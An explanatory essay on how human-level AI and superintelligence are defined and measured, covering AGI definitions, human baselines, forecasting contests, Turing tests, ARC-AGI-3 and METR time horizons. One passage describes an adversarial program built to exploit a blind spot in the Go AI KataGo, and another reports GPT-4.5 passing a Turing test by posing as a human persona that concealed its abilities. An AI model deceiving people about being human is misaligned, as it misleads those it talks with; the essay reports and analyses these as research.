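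Growth figures are easy to look up, but economists would still have to work out how much of the growth was due to AI. These definitions also ignore breadth. A narrow program that discovered how to make fusion power cheap might transform the economy even if it couldn't hold a conversation, and a system that could do everything might have little effect for years if governments banned it. By the time the effect is clear, it is too late to prepare for it.

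Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a faster test, in which an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues value the focus on a long, real-world task but warn that aiming only at profit could encourage dangerous behaviour. A system could also pass by luck. If a thousand systems each staked everything on a fair bet at nine to one, about a hundred would pass.

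### The upper line

Chalmers names three levels of machine intelligence in his argument for an intelligence explosion. AI, in his sense, is at least as intelligent as the average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He admits that these definitions assume we can compare the intelligence of different systems on one scale.

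The mouse comparison illustrates the idea but doesn't provide a unit of measurement. IQ doesn't provide one either, because it measures a person's position relative to other people. With a standard deviation of 15, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 400 for a machine would have no clear meaning, because no one in any population scores that high.

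The level that Morris and colleagues call artificial superintelligence needs no such unit, since a general system qualifies by outperforming everyone at a wide range of tasks, even by a small margin. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is more demanding because it requires a system to be much better than the best people in nearly every field, although "much" is hard to define.

Genewein and colleagues set their standard high, at the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years, partly to avoid this vagueness. They add that the system should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because people can do more with better tools. Without a limit, a group of people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

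Genewein and colleagues also mention a system that is hard to place among the usual levels because it matches experts in every field without surpassing them in any. They think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Nobody has ever been an expert in everything, and such a system could notice connections between fields that no single specialist would be likely to see.

Shane Legg's scale adds a step near the bottom called minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so even one forecaster can give dates for "AGI" that are years apart, depending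 on the definition.

Hassabis has proposed a test that belongs near the top of Legg's human range. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports the proposal. A great advantage is that physicists already know the answer, so they could recognise success at once.

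Passing would be astonishing, but it wouldn't show that a system met Hassabis's own definition, which also covers art, sport and everything else people can do. Failing wouldn't show that a system was below human level either, since almost every physicist of 1911 failed too. A system might also fail because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model.

The cutoff year also matters. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't arrive at the assumptions themselves, because there was too little data to infer them from and a starting point can't be deduced. Whether or not this is right about language models, finding the assumptions is the hardest part of the test. But Einstein had published a central one, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally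 the same, in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore already have part of what it was supposed to discover. Ending the training data in 1906 would make the test much harder.

### One system under every definition

Imagine a system called Quill, with these strengths and weaknesses:

- At 90 out of 100 kinds of cognitive task, including programming, translation and tax law, it does better than 95% of the people who have the skill. At proving theorems it beats everyone.
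- At the other ten, including running a project for several months and judging the mood of a meeting, it does better than only 30% of them.
- It needs thousands of examples to learn a card game that most people pick up in an evening.
- It can't control a robot.
- The tasks it does well make up 45% of all paid work by value, or 75% of non-physical work.
- Few companies use it yet, and the world economy is growing by 3% a year.
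- A version trained on texts from before 1911 doesn't find general relativity.

| Definition | Does Quill meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Median person at most cognitive tasks | Yes | It is well above the median at 90 of 100 |
| Median or better in all ten faculties | No | It learns too slowly |
| Minimal AGI | Probably not | Most people can learn a card game |
| All human cognitive abilities | No | It has several clear weaknesses |
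| OpenAI's charter, with physical work | No | It does 45% of the work |
| OpenAI's charter, without physical work | Yes | It does 75% of the work |
| Expert at non-physical work, including long projects | No | It can't manage long projects |
| Employment test | No | Many jobs include a task it does badly |
| DeepMind's grid, if "most" means 90% | Expert AGI | It is above the 90th percentile at 90 tasks |
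| DeepMind's grid, if "most" means 95% | Emerging AGI | It is below the 50th percentile at ten tasks |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No | It needs far more examples than people do |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | No verdict | Nobody knows its score or a person's |
| Transformative AI | Not yet | The economy hasn't changed much |
| Average human intelligence or more (AI) | Unclear | It depends how much each weakness counts |
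| Beyond the most intelligent person (AI+) | Probably not | It is below average at some mental tasks |
| Superintelligence (including AI++) | No | It beats everyone only at proving theorems |

The two rows for DeepMind's grid differ by two levels only because they count different shares of tasks as "most". The two rows for OpenAI's charter differ only in how they treat physical work. Better testing of Quill wouldn't resolve either difference, because everyone already agrees about what it can do.

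Improving Quill would also affect some verdicts more than others. If its developers taught it to control robots as well as a trained worker, it might meet the charter's definition with physical work included, but it would still need thousands of examples to learn a card game. If they instead fixed its need for so many examples, it might pass on all ten faculties while most plumbers and nurses noticed no difference. Someone choosing a definition should therefore start from the change they want to be warned about and ask which of Quill's weaknesses would prevent that change.

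## Choosing the humans to compare with

In the spring of 2026 a forecasting bot entered the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and programs estimate the chances of future events. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people took part heavily, which in earlier contests meant answering more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot also ranked 33rd against those 54, in the bottom half.

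Both rankings are correct. Most of the 1,130 people had probably answered too few questions to place high, so the bot could beat them easily. Anyone who says AI has reached the human level therefore has to say which humans they mean and under what conditions those people worked.

### From the average adult to the whole of science

Suppose adults average 100 on a test of reading contracts, with a standard deviation of 15, and an AI system scores 130. If scores follow a bell curve, the system beats about 98% of adults. But in a city of a million adults, about 23,000 would still do better. The best of them would score about 173, which is further above the system than the system is above the average adult.

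| Reference human | Assumed scores | How a system at 130 does |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | Mean 100, standard deviation 15 | Beats 98% |
| Graduates | Mean 110, standard deviation 15 | Beats 91% |
| Lawyers | Mean 125, standard deviation 10 | Beats 69% |
| Best of 1,000 adults | About 149 | Loses by 19 points |
| Best of a million adults | About 173 | Loses by 43 points |

The figures for the best people are the least reliable, because they depend on the extreme end of the curve, where there are few people to check it against.

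A team has no obvious place on this scale. As with companies, how much ten lawyers gain by working together depends on whether they can divide the work, and a merger agreement is easier to divide than a single clause.

The right human comparison depends on the decision. A law firm should compare an AI system with the lawyers it could hire instead. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may be choosing between the system and a friend who knows little about law, so for her the average adult is about right. Someone who fears that AI could outmanoeuvre governments should compare it with large, well-organised teams. To judge whether an AI's scientific result is new, we have to compare it with everything scientists have already found, because a result that surprises one expert may already be known to another.

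Most people would also fall short of an "average human" standard that required at least median ability in every mental faculty. Google DeepMind, for example, lists ten faculties and sets the standard at the human median or better in every one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair of them had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would.

### Time, pay, tools, practice and cost

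Chess programs beat top players at fast games first. In 1994 the program ChessGenius knocked Garry Kasparov out of a tournament in which each side had 25 minutes, but Deep Blue didn't beat him in a match at full tournament speed until 1997. Extra time helps people and machines by different amounts, so changing the time limit can change the winner. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. A week-long contest would therefore reveal more about the model's judgement than a half-hour one, which would mostly reward its speed.

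Practice matters just as much. For years, image recognition researchers gave the human error rate on ImageNet, a well-known test, as 5.1%. That figure came from one person, who had practised on 500 images. A second person, who had practised on 100, got about 12% wrong. AI Impacts (2020), which studies the history of AI progress, estimates that programs took three years to go from untrained to trained human level.

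Tools can make it unclear what a test measures. ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark for people and AI systems, shows entrants the current market price on some questions. *The copier line* found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. An entrant that copied the price would have outscored most of the field without forecasting anything. Human experts also use new tools. *Telling the Future* reports that top forecasters already use AI to gather information, so experts who work without it are becoming hard to find.

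Pay affects who turns up and how hard they try. Participants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 shared $5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A brilliant forecaster could probably earn more by trading.

Cost matters much more to whether AI will replace workers than to whether it can do the work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study of AI research tasks, an expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much as a model's. On the same budget, the model could have made about 32 attempts and submitted the best, if it could tell which one that was.

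### How wide the human range is

The choice of person matters less if people differ little in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have both argued that the differences are small on a scale that includes animals and possible machines. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* discusses their chart, which puts Einstein only just above the village idiot and the mouse far below both. If the chart is right, AI might take decades to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. There would be little time between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human survival.

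Chess doesn't fit this picture. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program reached a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957, and a program's rating first passed the best human's in 2006. On these figures, programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, gaining about 43 points a year, and then gained about 47 a year until 2020. The early ratings are rough, though, and the ratings for people and programs come from separate lists.

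*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that the crossing took more than 30 years. Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years for the video game StarCraft, ending in 2018, when a DeepMind program beat two professionals, though neither was the world champion. The blogger Scott Alexander had found the argument that the human range is narrow very convincing, but in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* he called the evidence against it, gathered by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, "overall very convincing". That evidence has gaps. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that testers have compared some programs only with experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed beginners.

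The two views may be about different things, since the chart compares minds and the chess ratings compare trained skills. A beginner and a champion have much the same kind of brain, and a large part of the gap comes from years of practice. But employers pay for trained skills, so for most practical purposes the human range is wide.

Machines can still cross a wide range of human ability quickly if developers spend enough money and computing power. Language models had overtaken the median member of the public on ForecastBench by October 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they had likely matched the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In mathematics, Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) reported in June that the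 best model had scored 6 out of 10 on a set of unseen problems, short of top mathematicians. Five months later, a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. In fields like these, comparing AI with experts instead of average adults might now move the date of human-level AI by a year or two, whereas in chess it would have moved it by decades.

### Chess after 1997

A rating based on many games is better evidence of who is stronger at chess than a single match. AI Impacts notes that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in May 1997, by 3½ points to 2½, doesn't show that the machine was the stronger player, though many people concluded from it that machines were now better than people at chess. If Kasparov was 100 rating points better, so that he would score 64% on average, and 40% of their games were draws, Deep Blue would still win a six-game match about one time in nine. By rating,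 machines passed people in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov, the top-rated human, had 2851.

Meanwhile Kasparov had tried a different reference human, a player with a computer. In 1998 he played a match in which both players could consult one, and organisers later held tournaments that let people and programs team up as they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one of these in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at working out which program to trust in each position. For several years, a good player with a machine could beat the same machine playing alone. By the mid-2010s programs had become so strong that a person's advice probably added little and could easily make the moves worse.

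So machines passed people at chess twice, first when they could beat a person and later when a person could no longer improve their play. The second date matters more for jobs, because an employer has a reason to keep a worker as long as the worker improves the machine's results.

### Go after 2016

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and AI Impacts counts Go programs as superhuman from 2017. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, a free program much stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it won most of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play. When developers trained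 KataGo to resist this attack, researchers found others.

KataGo would still easily beat anyone who just tried to play good Go. *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, a short forum post, distinguishes the stage where a system beats people at the normal version of a task from a later stage where it also beats people who look for its weaknesses. KataGo had reached only the earlier stage.

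In a way, this was an unfair test. If an opponent could play a human champion millions of times in private, and the champion remembered nothing between games, the opponent would probably find a weakness that loses games. But a real champion learns from the first defeat, while KataGo kept losing in the same way until its developers retrained it. Someone who wants AI to guard a bank's computers should assume that attackers will study it for such weaknesses, which matter much less in an AI that sorts holiday photographs.

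The human standard has also changed. The writer Henrik Karlsson writes that people played Go more inventively after the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that let them build tools to see how it chose its moves. AI Impacts thinks the highest human chess rating on record, 2882, is probably higher than it would have been without machines to learn from. Anyone who claims that a system beats the best human therefore needs to give the date of the comparison.

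### Translation in 2018

In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored sentences one at a time, and the difference between the system's scores and those of professional translators was not statistically significant.

Two other groups soon tested the claim again. Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to judge both separate sentences and whole articles. On accuracy, the translators had no clear preference between the human and machine versions of single sentences, but they preferred the human versions of whole articles. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a machine translation may use "he" where it should use "she", or the reverse. Readers can miss this error in a single sentence but notice it when the rest of the article shows whom the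 sentence is about.

Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that half of the test material had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler, and so easier for a machine. On material originally written in Chinese, human translators did better than the machine. Professional translators also saw a bigger gap between human and machine than other raters did.

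Microsoft's result held for the test it used, and a company that needs translations of short, separate phrases might even prefer that test. But the comparison was specific to its raters and text length as well as its translators, and the phrase "human parity" in the announcement didn't specify any of these. The lack of a significant difference was also weak evidence of equality, since a small or insensitive test can miss a real difference.

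### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros are closely connected with the spacing of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper.

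The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Members confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept it. This is about as firm as a test result can be, and the comparison group was every mathematician who had tried to prove the hypothesis over 167 years.

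However, the winner was a person working with a machine. Alpöge directed the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he hadn't yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. To separate their contributions, we would need to know how far Claude would have got with a beginner, or with nobody, and how far Alpöge would have got without Claude.

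Other results from the autumn suggest that AI can sometimes do mathematics without expert guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's long, expert-guided work and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind, acting on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a rotating ball keeps its axis in place. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), that an internal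 Anthropic model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it.

A person may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public. It runs to more than 900 pages, and he had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor called it credible and without major gaps, but Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. If Masullo's proof holds up, AI will have been faster than mathematicians at this problem, but it won't have done something that no person could do.

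In September, before either of these proofs, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had questioned whether solving problems is the right measure. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog, accepts that AI can solve major open problems. But it says the primary goal is conceptual understanding, and calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for it. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people couldn't do it any other way. It is no longer a sure sign when nobody has yet understood the proof.

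The medallists are mainly concerned with what people gain from mathematics, so their statement isn't an argument that AI is worse at it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the standards for understanding have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. He is right that mathematicians already accept such proofs, but people wrote those pages, and somebody understood each part at the time. The medallists' point means that a claim that AI is "better than the best mathematicians" has to name the task. By December 2026 AI had clearly outdone every mathematician at settling certain open questions, but those results don't show whether it is better at choosing which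 questions to ask or at explaining the answers.

### Forecasters against bots

Forecasting ability has no absolute scale, since a perfect record on easy questions doesn't show skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that we can only rank forecasters against each other, and that including familiar groups, such as the general public or intelligence analysts, makes the ranking meaningful.

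Metaculus, the website that runs the Cup, also runs a stricter contest. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus reported that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was only 0.26 over the summer. The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the true outcome a 60% chance and giving it 49%, while a gap of 0.26 is the difference between 60% and 59.8%.

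That gap is far too small to show that the professionals are still better, but it doesn't show that the teams are equal either. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points in each direction, so either team could be several points ahead. The evidence is much clearer that the bots have nearly closed a gap that was once large.

The result changes if we compare individuals instead of teams. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot over the summer, so the best individual forecaster was still human, although the teams were almost level. Wilson's combined team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a comparison has to specify which AIs it includes as well as which humans.

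In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, AIs took first, second and fifth place in September. Telling the Future regards tournaments like this as "exhibition results" rather than strict contests. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own work for clients, but admits that its sample is small. It also says Metaculus' professionals have led "by a large margin" in every quarter, which was no longer true in 2026. Its better point is that Metaculus' questions are all short-term. A bot that reads thousands of news stories has an obvious advantage on questions settled within months, but perhaps much less of one on questions settled in ten years.

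### How to measure a human baseline

Most benchmarks have no ranked group of professionals to compare with, so testers have to recruit people themselves. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (2025). They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. They advise testers to choose the population they want to measure, then recruit a sample that represents it. They also recommend giving people and AI systems the same questions under conditions as similar as possible, and reporting the results with a margin of error.

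The number of experts tested is easy to neglect. Suppose ten experts average 120 on the contract test, with a standard deviation of 15. The true average for such experts could easily be anywhere from 109 to 131. A system that scored 125 would beat the average of these ten, but we couldn't tell whether it would beat the average for experts in general. With a hundred experts, the range would shrink to about 117 to 123.

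When testers use the best human attempt as the baseline, the baseline usually rises with the number of people who try. If experts' scores average 120 with a standard deviation of 15, the best of two will score about 128 on average and the best of ten about 143. On some of Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks, the baseline was the better of only two experts, so a larger group would probably have produced a higher baseline.

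Testers also need to check that the humans did the work themselves. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of the online workers they had paid to summarise texts had used a language model. Testers who use such workers as a baseline are partly comparing AI with AI. Watching people work, or testing them in person, costs more but avoids the problem.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI can do in chemistry and biology, turns similar advice into specific requirements. Developers should report the number of human participants, how they were recruited, their qualifications, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as experts' judgements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio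 benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from that spring against the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but not consistently, and some details appeared in none of them.

Good baselines are scarce partly because they are expensive. At about $9,000 an attempt, having thirty experts try each of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks would have cost over $2 million. As AI improves, testers also have fewer suitable people to recruit. They can find a hundred competent lawyers, but there may be only a few dozen people in the world who could provide a useful comparison on a particular mathematical problem.

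## Testing a system and reading the scores

Recruiting the right people doesn't help much if the test measures the wrong ability. Arguments about human-level AI mostly rely on four kinds of test: holding a conversation, learning an unfamiliar game, finishing long programming tasks, and doing work that people are paid to do.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing proposed the conversation test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. He started with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. In the version researchers usually run now, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine, both claiming to be the person, and has to decide which one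 is human.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used an easier version of the test, in which each interrogator talked to a single partner for five minutes. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, so the title slightly overstates the result.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to the harder version, with 126 students and 158 online workers as interrogators and human partners. After five-minute chats, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa 3.1 56% of the time. They weren't just guessing, because they chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, 23% of the time.

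GPT-4.5 did this well only when the experimenters told it to imitate a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who usually wrote fewer than five words, never ended a sentence with a full stop and didn't know much about the world. When they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of the time. Jones and Bergen don't think this matters, because a developer could train the model to behave like the 19-year-old all the time.

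That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass, but the instructions worked partly by hiding what the model could do. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a partner human because it didn't know something, they were unusually likely to be right. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what its users want it to measure. It is doubtful that the imitation game is a valid test of intelligence, because a machine can fail by being too clever. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness, and it works well as one. It shows that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat, which is useful to anyone worried about fraud.

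Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the 19-year-old's personality, since interrogators were right 64% of the time. But the standard turned out to be fairly easy to meet, since interrogators were right only 77% of the time against ELIZA, which has almost no abilities. Some of them thought ELIZA was the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

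A win rate of 73% also means that interrogators could detect a difference between the machine and a person, but they took it as a sign that the machine was the human. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time.

### Look-up tables and leaked answers

In 1981, long before Maudlin described his table, the American philosopher Ned Block used the same idea to argue that no conversation test could prove intelligence. In his version, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits within the test's time limit. Their machine finds one that matches the conversation so far and sends its next line, so all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers.

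Defenders of the test reply that we judge other people by their behaviour too. Turing pointed out that someone who rejects this kind of evidence can never know that anybody else thinks, and that we avoid the problem by politely assuming that everyone does. This is a good answer to a critic who demands more proof from machines than from people, but a weaker one to Block, because we have other evidence about people. We know that their brains are like our own and that nobody has filled them with prepared conversations.

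A better reply starts from the fact that nobody could build the table, which Maudlin accepts. In Jones and Bergen's test, a message could have up to 300 characters. Suppose an interrogator sends four messages of that length. By a classic estimate, English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2¹²⁰⁰, or 10³⁶¹, sensible ways to write those messages. The table would need an entry for each, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real program that passes must therefore produce its replies in a way that needs far less storage. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this kind of calculation to argue that passing a long enough conversation test is good evidence of intelligence, though not proof.

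A written exam doesn't have this protection, because the answers to 500 fixed questions fit on a few pages. If they are on the web, a model may have learned them during training. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without having seen them, but 150 have leaked and it has memorized their answers. It will get those 150 right, plus 60% of the other 350, for a score of 72%, and nobody could tell from the score alone that memory added 12 points.

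GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor scored 78.5%. The flaws were already public, so OpenAI worried that Astra might have read about them and built another version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. If a model does much worse on new items that are no harder than the old ones, its old score probably came partly from memory.

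### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 takes the precaution further by making every task unfamiliar. It comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, and applies his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The player gets a series of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is.

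The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. Thinking time doesn't count, so a system that thinks for an hour and makes ten moves scores higher than one that tries a thousand moves in a minute. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Because this leaves out people who gave up, the baseline is probably a little harder to match than a typical person's performance.

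ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for the same model, on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish in full. The two sets of scores differ only in the harness used. In the standard harness, the model keeps the notes it writes but loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

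| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column but come from different effort settings. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. The model did better with OpenAI's memory features and no extended reasoning than at maximum effort without those features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

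The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that harness. But the other harness is arguably closer to human conditions, since the people in the baseline didn't forget their reasoning between moves. An employer should care about the harness the system will have at work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the higher score when it declared an AGI era. The criticism is fair insofar as the score depends on both the model and the harness, but nobody uses a model without some harness.

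With OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, said Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

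ARC Prize warned when it released the test that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a new employee may have to work out what the goal should be while other people change it. The count of actions also doesn't account for what the model and the human players had learned before the game began. The result is still strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data, because it is hard to see how anyone could finish these games so efficiently without learning their rules.

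### How long a task can be

METR measures how difficult a task can be before an AI system is likely to fail at it, and uses the time people need as its measure of difficulty. Most of the tasks are in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours.
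2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.
4. The human time at which the predicted chance is 50% is the system's 50% time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

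The name causes misunderstandings. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the system usually finishes them several times faster. It doesn't mean that the system can do half of everything people do in two hours, because METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to be very different.

The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. It is much shorter if we require more than an even chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, it was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the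 spring of 2026, reached about 16 hours at 50%, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at about 4 hours at 80%.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that METR publishes nothing at 95% or 99%. METR replies that a 99% figure would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could change it completely. For example, extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives about seven minutes at 90% and seven seconds at 99%, but the 99% figure isn't credible.

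Marcus is right that reliability matters, especially in long tasks, because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps. To reach 90%, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. This can make progress look sudden. A system that learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes goes from failing most 100-step jobs to finishing most of them, even though its first attempt at each step is no better than before.

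If steady bad luck of this kind explained all the failures, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth, probably because tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to an employer than a 50% chance of success on every task, because the employer can learn which tasks to give it.

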